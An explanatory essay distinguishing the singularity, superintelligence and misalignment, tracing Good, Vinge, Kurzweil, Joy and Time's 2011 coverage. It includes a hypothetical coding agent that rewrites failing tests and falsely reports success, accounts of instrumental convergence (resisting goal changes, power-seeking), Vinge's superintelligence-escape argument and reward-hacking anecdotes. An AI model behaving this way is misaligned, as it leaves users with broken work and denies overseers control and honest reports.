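# How Popular Writing Merged the Singularity, Superintelligence and AI Misalignment

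## The three ideas and how they depend on one another

Accelerating change, superintelligence and misalignment are three ideas about technology and artificial intelligence (AI) that popular writers often combine into one story, usually called "the singularity". In this story, technology advances faster and faster, machines become more intelligent than people, and the machines then pursue their own goals. Each part is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

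Accelerating change is the claim that technology of all kinds, including ships and crops as well as computers, improves at an ever faster rate. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended, and this can happen at any level of ability.

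"Technological singularity" has several meanings. Some writers use it for very rapid change, and some for a point beyond which prediction fails. Others mean an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI. The process that would drive this loop is called recursive self-improvement. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known arguments that AI poses such a risk depend on both superintelligence and misalignment, but very little on accelerating change.

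### Each idea without the others

Economic growth has already accelerated without thinking machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom repeats the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled in size every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. One more jump of that size would bring a doubling about every two weeks. Hanson has also modelled a future economy in which computer copies of human brains do the skilled work, and found doubling times on the order of months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that this model contains no agent smarter than any existing human.

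Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity or misalignment. Suppose that computers improve slowly for two centuries, until a laboratory finds the right algorithms and builds one superintelligent machine. The machine does what its owners ask, and they never ask it to design another, so progress does not accelerate. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for most of this scenario in *The Singularity* (2010). He considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware, accepted that human-level AI might take centuries, and thought it quite possible that advanced machines would decline to build successors because their designers had made them that way.

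An AI system can be misaligned without being very capable. In a hypothetical example, a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits programs by itself, to repair billing software that fails three of its forty automatic tests. The agent changes the expected answers in those three tests to match the software's wrong ones, then reports that all forty tests pass. The company wanted a working program, but the agent pursued passing tests, so customers keep getting wrong bills. This could happen even if the agent were a mediocre programmer and AI never improved further.

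Much simpler systems have done the same kind of thing. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the arguments for AI catastrophe, recounts several cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top edge, but it just stood the red brick on end and let go.

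Thorstad also shows that the word "misalignment" is used broadly. Some authors apply it to an agent's goals and others to its behaviour, and on the usual definitions even a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned. In that sense misalignment is close to inevitable and mostly harmless. An AI that would accept the loss of human control over the future to achieve its goals is far more misaligned, and an agent putting a bucket on its head is poor evidence that anyone will build such an AI.

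### What the growth claims say in numbers

Popular accounts use "exponential" for any curve that looks steep, but the word has an exact meaning. The difference between exponential growth and other steep growth matters here because only some kinds of growth ever reach a singular point.

Let x stand for the level of technology, starting at 1. If x grows in proportion to itself, then dx/dt = x and x = e^t, which doubles about every 0.69 units of time. x becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no moment on the curve differs in kind from any other.

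If growth instead depends on the square of the level, dx/dt = x², then dividing by x² and integrating gives x = 1/(1 − t), whose denominator is zero at t = 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings take exactly one unit in total.

| Time t | Exponential, dx/dt = x | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = x² |
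|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 | about 22,000 | no value |

Chalmers describes a process of this second kind and calls it a speed explosion. Suppose that computer speed doubles for every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, so the pattern must break down before the four years are up, but speed might still approach the physical limits in a fairly short time. He also stresses that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, since machines could keep getting faster without getting more intelligent,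 or the reverse.

An intelligence explosion depends on a different number. Suppose each improvement to an AI system lets it find, on average, k further improvements of the same size. One improvement then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − k), so the process ends after 2 improvements in all when k = 0.5 and after 10 when k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total after fifty rounds from just under 10 improvements to more than 1,200.

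Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be about 21%. His argument for an explosion therefore depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still finds the thesis fairly plausible.

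Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, and labels three outcomes: an "intelligence fizzle" for k below 1, "combustion" for k slightly above 1, and "explosion" for k far above 1 with little delay between steps. The delay matters as much as k does. In the first human-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch it and shut it down. Without the small share of neutrons that came out late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky says the reactor is only an illustration and is not evidence about minds.

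So a rising curve of computer speeds, however long, does not determine the value of k. Decades of exponential progress in chips, made by human engineers, are consistent with AI research by AI either fizzling out or accelerating explosively. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the subject, notes that human researchers might make AI leap ahead without recursive self-improvement, and that recursive self-improvement might start gradually. It also mentions the researcher Paul Christiano, whose "slow takeoff", despite its name, ends in hyperbolic growth.

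### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky had tried to clarify the vocabulary some years earlier in a short essay on MIRI's blog (MIRI, 2007). He identified three schools of thought that used the word "singularity" and separated each one's modest core claim from its strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely |
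| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than gadgets alone could | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows rapidly |

He named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay spread the term "singularity", as an advocate of the event horizon. He listed the statistician I. J. Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion.

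Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another. Faster progress brings smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds make progress faster and the future stranger. The strong claims, however, conflict. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. On the strong event-horizon view, no such forecast is possible, and on the strong explosion view, progress will be far above the old curve. The strong explosion claim is also hard to reconcile with the event horizon, since it is a forecast about what superhuman minds will do.

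Yudkowsky was irritated to see the schools "mashed up into Singularity paste". He thought a fourth meaning was worse, one that people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. This version, which contains no testable claim, is that some crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge thing to happen and that the whole business is a religion for geeks.

None of the three schools is about misalignment. Any compatible set of the six claims in the table could be true of machines that serve people faithfully. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that whether an AI's rise to great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and that a sudden takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good. Chalmers likewise argues first that an intelligence explosion may happen, and only then asks which values the machines should have.

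### Good's passage, clause by clause

The three ideas are logically connected, and the connection appears in a 1965 passage by Good that nearly everyone in this literature quotes. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, never used the word "singularity". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

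I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This defines superintelligence but does not imply that anyone will build it. His next step, that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", follows from the word "all". A machine that beat every human at everything except engineering would not meet the definition.

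From there Good infers that the machine "could design even better machines". This assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine is not already as good as physics permits. Given that assumption, Chalmers supplies the reasoning. People designed this machine, and it is a better designer than people are, so it can design something better than they could, which means something better than itself. Good says only that the machine "could" do this, since it may have the capacity but lack the motive, the money or the permission.

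When Good writes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he moves from "could" to "would", and from one better machine to an endless series. This step requires k to be at least 1, or Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Good argues for neither and relies on the word "unquestionably" instead. His remark that human intelligence "would be left far behind" adds less than it seems to, because his definition already put the machine far ahead and the explosion only widens the gap.

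Good then draws his famous conclusion that the machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" is important because people could stop inventing only if the machines invented on their behalf, and nothing earlier in the sentence establishes whom the machines will act for. Good saw this gap and added a condition about the machine's goals and conduct, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

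People who quote the sentence tend to stop before that clause. The documentary maker James Barrat wrote in *Our Final Invention*, in a passage extracted as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that the condition is almost always left out. Chalmers's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* all end the quotation at "need ever make", while Bostrom's book prints the whole sentence. The omission does not necessarily mean that a writer was unconcerned about control. Yudkowsky and MIRI worried about uncontrolled AI more than almost anyone, and Good himself repeated the line about the last invention without the condition in another passage, which appears on organism.earth's page of quotations from the paper. But a reader who sees only the short version reads about superintelligence, a feedback loop and a future in which people no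 longer need to invent anything, without the condition that the machine be kept under control.

In biographical notes from 1998 that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He suspected that the same feedback loop would have the opposite outcome because he had changed his mind about whether people could control the machines.

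### Why the condition might fail

According to the orthogonality thesis, great intelligence does not bring good goals with it, so Good's condition would not be met automatically. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis can be true even if there are moral facts that a fully rational being would obey. Yudkowsky supports the thesis by describing how to build an agent that pursues paperclips. If a system can work out how many paperclips each possible action would produce, connecting its answers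 to its actions creates such an agent, and better answers make it more powerful.

The thesis is about what is possible, but a critic can reasonably ask what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and so dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic. This argument counts against a sharp separation of intelligence and values in animals, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's construction, which doesn't require evolution.

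Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection, which Häggström (2021) reports in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They argued that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The word means general intelligence in the prediction of superintelligent machines, but only skill at serving a given goal in the claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal. A defender can try to use the narrower meaning throughout, and Good's loop seems to permit this, because designing a better machine means finding ways to achieve a given goal.

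Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give agents reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Odd goals might therefore lead to harmful behaviour. An agent that wants to count sand next year has a reason to keep existing until then and, Bostrom adds, a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal in the meantime. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that, under the orthogonality thesis, there is no guarantee that a capable system will care about human welfare or dislike power, and instrumental convergence then proposes power-seeking as the default.

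Convergence also conflicts with the event-horizon school, whose strong claim is that nobody can predict a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict. In 2013 he used Deep Blue to make the opposite point, that its programmers could not predict its moves but could predict that it would win. Anyone who warns that a superintelligence would resist being switched off is predicting how a superhuman mind would behave, and so has to reject the strong claim.

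How much convergence proves is in dispute. Thorstad splits it into three claims, each stronger than the last. The first, that power would help with many goals, is easy to accept. The second, that many agents will therefore pursue power, is harder to accept because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. As evidence that language models understand such limits, he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence against the idea of a machine too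 literal-minded to understand an instruction. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act, since the coding agent in the invented example might also explain, if asked, why nobody should edit the tests.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if an explosion is fast by human standards, plans that depend on people noticing a misbehaving AI and restraining it are unlikely to work for long. A high k shortens the time available to correct a misaligned AI, but it does not cause the misalignment.

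### Four forms of blending

Links like these are legitimate when an author states and defends them. Blending, by contrast, means treating a claim about one of the three ideas as if it were a claim about another. It takes four forms.

The simplest is *one word for several ideas*. The wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, lists meanings of "singularity" that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Someone who says "the singularity is near" may be forecasting cheap solar panels or the end of human control. A listener cannot tell which threat model (a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about) the speaker has in mind, if any.

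*Borrowed evidence* is evidence for one idea that a writer counts as evidence for another. A chart of computer speeds since 1950 supports accelerating change. To use it as support for an intelligence explosion, a writer has to add the claim that k for AI research is at least 1, which the chart does not show. Likewise, the coding agent that edits its tests is evidence of misalignment, but not of when superintelligence will come. Bostrom is open about how the ideas connect. He grants that someone impressed by the growth curves may find it hard to imagine an economy that doubles in weeks without minds much faster than ours, but says that his own case does not rely on the curves.

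*Borrowed refutation* is the same mistake in reverse, treating evidence against one idea as evidence against another. Stalled chip progress would weaken the case for Kurzweil's curves, and returns on AI research that shrank until k settled at 0.5 would weaken the case for Good's explosion, but the billing software would still be broken either way. Similarly, a training method that stopped coding agents from cheating would not change k.

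The last form, *one camp*, treats people with different views as a single group. Kurzweil expects smooth curves, Hanson a gradual and widely shared speed-up, and Yudkowsky a sudden and local one that could go very badly. Both critics and admirers can group them as singularity believers and take any one of them to speak for the others. Even a careful writer can do this. Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil until he read the 1998 notes.

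## Vinge's 1993 essay, Kurzweil's books and Time's 2011 cover

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" to cover all three ideas, but he also explained how he got from one to the next. Writers who adopted the word from him kept some of these steps and dropped others. When Time magazine put the singularity on its cover in February 2011, the headline was about people becoming immortal.

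### Vinge's argument

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version of the talk that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, Vinge starts from accelerating change, which he calls the central feature of the century. Two sentences later he says he expects a far greater change, caused by the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He sees four routes to it. Computers could "wake up", or a large network could do so together with its users. Links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists could improve the human intellect. Having several routes makes him more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

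The first three routes need better hardware, so Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware as evidence for a date. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Knowing that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, he wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge then argues that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds in even less time. Acceleration first leads to superhuman intelligence and later results from it, and these two claims need different evidence. Hardware trends are relevant to the first. The second is Good's intelligence explosion, which Vinge compares to the way people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. This analogy makes one great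 jump in speed plausible, but it is weaker support for a series of jumps, because people did not go on to design better brains.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. In that case, computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Improvements in hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress, and the runaway would never come. The automation of design work is the right thing to watch, because an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can take over the design of machines.

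In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge quotes this passage, which is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation, but thinks von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and says that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

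Prediction fails as a result. Vinge reports that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable in the near future. For what happens a month or two after the event, he offers only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

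Most of Vinge's case for danger also rests on that analogy. He quotes Good's condition that the machine be docile, then rejects it, arguing that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. In response, Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One day for the captors would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to plan. Vinge makes escape believable, but he assumes that the machine would want to escape, and readers accept this because they picture themselves as the prisoner. Instrumental convergence is a later attempt to explain why a machine with goals very unlike ours might also want to escape.

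Vinge also doubts that rules built into the machine's mind would work. He argues that any rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Because this argument is about incentives, it would apply even if engineers knew exactly how to write the rules. He lists human extinction as one possible result and thinks that others may be more frightening, such as minds equal to ours kept as components of larger ones. He does not describe a machine that pursues a goal its makers specified badly. Misalignment appears only in general terms, as superior minds that nobody can make follow anyone's wishes.

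### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor who wanted to time his products' release well. From about 1980 he collected figures on how fast technologies improved, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) he derived a general law from them. He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process uses the methods of the previous stage to create the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, and the rate of growth itself rises. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the law to both.

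His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Exponential growth would be a straight line on this graph, but the plotted line curves upwards. Kurzweil found that performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, and a sixth technology to then continue the trend.

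Kurzweil then extends his argument from computers to progress in general, whose rate he believes doubles every decade. If we apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, the twenty-first century's first decade brings 20 years of progress at the rate when the century began, its second brings 40 and its tenth brings 10,240. The total is 20,460, which fits his claim of about twenty thousand years of progress in one century. A smoothly rising rate would give just under 15,000. But there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress" as there is for instructions per second per dollar, and the graph of 49 machines doesn't provide one.

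Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates remain finite, so the growth he describes never reaches a mathematical singularity. He uses the word for how the steepest stretch of growth would look to people whose minds had not been enhanced. Even critics overlook this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to a function that breaks down, usually by going to infinity, then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend, which does not break down at any date.

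In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition does not include superhuman minds. Kurzweil also quotes the von Neumann remark that Vinge had considered close but incomplete. He identifies two ideas in it, acceleration and singularity, and treats it as a statement of the main idea, without suggesting that anything is missing.

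Kurzweil still includes superintelligence, as part of the curve. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. But he expects people to become these scientists by merging with their machines. He also rejects the opaque wall. He had felt it when he finished his first book in the 1980s, but after twenty more years of thinking he believed that people could say meaningful things about life beyond it.

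### How he reached 2045

Kurzweil calculates the date in *The Singularity Is Near* from estimates of computing capacity. He assumes that ten billion human brains can each perform 10¹⁶ computations per second, for a total of 10²⁶. He then multiplies computing power per dollar by annual spending to estimate how much new capacity the world will buy in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
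| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computation per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computations per second bought per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil sets the date of the Singularity at 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to reach a billion times human capacity. He rejects the early 2030s because merely matching human capacity is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. Between those dates, the price of computation falls by a factor of a billion. Computation per dollar must therefore double thirty times in perhaps fourteen years, or once every five or six months, so the forecast depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. *The Prophet*, a later profile of Kurzweil in The New Republic, says computing power grew 20 quadrillion times in eighty years, which averages one doubling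 every eighteen months.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, raises a simpler objection in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, its reconstruction of the argument. It is unclear why the decisive moment should come at a billion times human capacity when matching human capacity would already seem disruptive. The group suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened.

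Software is the bigger gap. Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough and expects the programs to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he never compares this progress with the hardware schedule, so even fast progress might deliver the software later than the hardware. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed the same point.

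In his own questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil says that machine intelligence will redesign itself in ever faster cycles, and that the singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow. He is describing an intelligence explosion, but he dates it with a curve of computing prices, and his calculation doesn't include AIs designing other AIs.

### Joy's three technologies

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew a different conclusion from the same curve. In autumn 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar, heard him argue that people would become robots or fuse with them, and took home part of Kurzweil's next book. The meeting led to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. Until the year before the essay appeared, Joy had expected Moore's law to end around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could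 last another thirty years, and that by 2030 engineers would probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

Joy worried most about self-replication. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake or malicious act might spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but small groups or even individuals might soon be able to use these newer technologies with knowledge alone. Accelerating change brings this danger closer but doesn't cause the spread itself, since an engineered plague would spread just as fast if technology stopped improving.

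Joy also repeats two warnings about intelligent machines, neither of which depends on a machine having a badly specified goal. The first is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Joy found in Kurzweil's book. In it, machines never seize power, but people rely on them for more and more decisions until switching them off would be suicide. The second comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. These threats need different remedies. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots to support people, perhaps for a long while, but such a tax would do nothing about a plague.

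Kurzweil opposed Joy's proposal to give up some lines of research, but defended his view that the dangerous technologies were feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take that long at the current rate of progress. Because he expected progress to accelerate, he calculated that they would take only twenty-five years, which meant that the dangers would also arrive sooner.

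### The paragraphs on unfriendly AI

Kurzweil's 2005 chapter on "promise and peril" takes up Joy's three technologies, with robotics standing for "strong AI", meaning AI at or beyond the human level. Most of its 36 pages are about subjects other than AI. The *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* calls it puzzling that the section on dangers has scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. The defences he asks for are also mainly against those two: antiviral drugs, monitoring for new pathogens and a nanobot immune system. Joy's emphasis on replicators probably partly explains this, because a chapter answering him would naturally follow his list.

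Kurzweil's section on protection from "unfriendly" AI has three paragraphs. He cites Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time. He concedes that no absolute protection exists and recommends a free market, in which each small step has to win customers. He also says AI will be inside human bodies and brains, and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Some pages later he advises people to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the hope that future machines will inherit them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds, and he explains why with Vinge's argument against confinement, that a greater intelligence will always get round the precautions of a lesser one.

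Much therefore depends on the merger. According to the review, a merged intelligence would at first reflect the values of the wealthy and powerful. Vinge had already argued that enhancing people was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI, and he had wanted it to be clearly safer. He could not say that it was, because enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" with instincts shaped by deadly competition, and a mind built from nothing might even be kinder. The merger argument also covers only machines that are joined to people. Kurzweil himself expects a later, "postbiological" era, in which he can only hope that human values still have influence.

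### Time's cover story

Lev Grossman's 2011 story for Time, with the cover headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", reached a far larger public than an essay in *Whole Earth Review*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?* notes that it was the cover story in the American, European, Asian and South Pacific editions.

Readers could find more than one definition of the singularity. *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (The Next Web, 2011) quotes Grossman's definition of it as the moment when technology changes so fast and so deeply that the result is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Grossman took the definition almost verbatim from Kurzweil's 2001 essay. In the body of the story, though, Grossman uses the term for the transformation of our species into something that people of 2011 would not recognise.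 That definition covers smarter machines, merger with them, uploaded minds and even annihilation.

Grossman argues that computers are getting faster at an increasing rate, so they might one day match human intelligence, and he sees no reason for them to stop there. They would take over their own development from slower human designers and become far more intelligent than we are. In Kurzweil's version, hyper-intelligent AI with advanced nanotechnology could then cure ageing, or people could move their minds into computers and robots, so anyone who lived until 2045 might never have to die.

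Each step needs something that the previous one does not provide. Getting from speed to human-level thought takes the right software, and Grossman returns to this when he cites the biologist Dennis Bray's objection that living cells can adopt vastly more states than circuits. Getting from human-level AI to an explosion requires returns on AI research that do not diminish, which Grossman doesn't discuss. The last step, to immortality, works only if the machines use their abilities on our behalf. Grossman quotes Good's passage at length but stops just before its condition about control, which Vinge had included.

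Grossman also combines two schools that Yudkowsky had shown to be in conflict. He tells readers that nobody can predict how smarter-than-human minds will behave, since anyone who could would be equally smart. He then passes on Kurzweil's forecasts for the years after 2045, in which every hour brings a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs and human intelligence spreads through all the matter in the universe. He remarks that the future is unknowable by definition but that Kurzweil is full of theories about it, and does not discuss the conflict further.

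Grossman discusses danger in one sentence near the beginning, about computers that might annihilate us, and in one paragraph much later. There he reports that Kurzweil admits nobody knows what an advanced AI would choose to do, adds that it "might not feel like competing with us for resources", and mentions that the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) wants AI to be friendly. He closes with a joke about the Darwinian error of introducing a superior life-form into one's own habitat. He doesn't explain why a machine might want resources, as instrumental convergence does. He spends six consecutive paragraphs on life extension, including rejuvenated mice and the 200 pills and supplements that Kurzweil took each day.

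Grossman's choice of people points the same way. Besides Kurzweil, he gives space to Aubrey de Grey, who wants to repair the damage of ageing, and to the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had simulated about 10,000 neurons of a rat's brain and hoped to simulate a whole human brain within ten years. Bray is the dissenter, and Grossman writes that the serious critics mostly doubt that a computer can truly become intelligent. He quotes nobody who thinks a computer can become intelligent and fears what it would do, although such people worked at the institute he mentions. He says that "Singularitarians" disagree about what will happen and when, but then describes them all as sharing one worldview and unable to believe that everyone else is still watching television.

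Other writers took different things from the story. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* described it as respectful and focused mostly on Kurzweil and de Grey. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced it to five predictions, under a warning that artificial intelligence may overtake our species and make it obsolete by 2045. The same story was thus used to discuss both eternal life and human replacement. Catholic News Agency's *Of human value* copied the definition about rapid change, then said it meant computers becoming more intelligent than humans and taking the lead in everything. The column treated a claim about the speed of technology as a claim about who will be in charge. This one case cannot show how most readers understood the story, but the wording of the definition made the mistake easy.

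### What entered the word and what left it

| | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Time, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence of the singularity | Greater-than-human intelligence | Very rapid change that transforms human life | Transformation of the human species |
| Date | Between 2005 and 2030 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Can people foresee what follows? | Only by analogy | Yes, in many respects | No, but Kurzweil's forecasts follow |
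| Can people control the machines? | Probably not | No guarantee, but merger should preserve human values | Unknown |
| Immortality | Part of the best case | A main benefit | The headline |

The question of control faded as a single year replaced Vinge's range of years and the merger of people with machines went from a possibility to the expected outcome. Immortality became more prominent. Vinge discussed it only near the end of his essay, when he asked what people would want if they could have their most extravagant hopes, and even then he saw a difficulty. A mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might look back and feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Grossman's story raises the question of identity in one line of a list, where he asks whether he would still be himself after scanning his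 consciousness into a computer.

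## Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

The Singularity Institute, which Grossman mentioned briefly in his Time story, worked on AI, but Kurzweil had made the word "singularity" famous in a different sense. In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference and its brand to Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had co-founded, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its director had worried in an open LessWrong discussion earlier in 2012 that the word "singularity" kept away people the institute wanted to reach, but the official reason for the change was narrower.

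### What the founders wanted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to MIRI's own history, their goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That January, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) had called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, so building AI quickly seemed like a way to protect humanity.

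In a 2001 announcement, the Singularity Institute said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building an AI that could understand and improve itself (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). It still described itself on its website as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" when Nova (2004) copied the text into a blog post.

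By then its research had already turned to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features a benevolent AI would need. But he later admitted that he had thought of this work as a precaution, and had not been sure that a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

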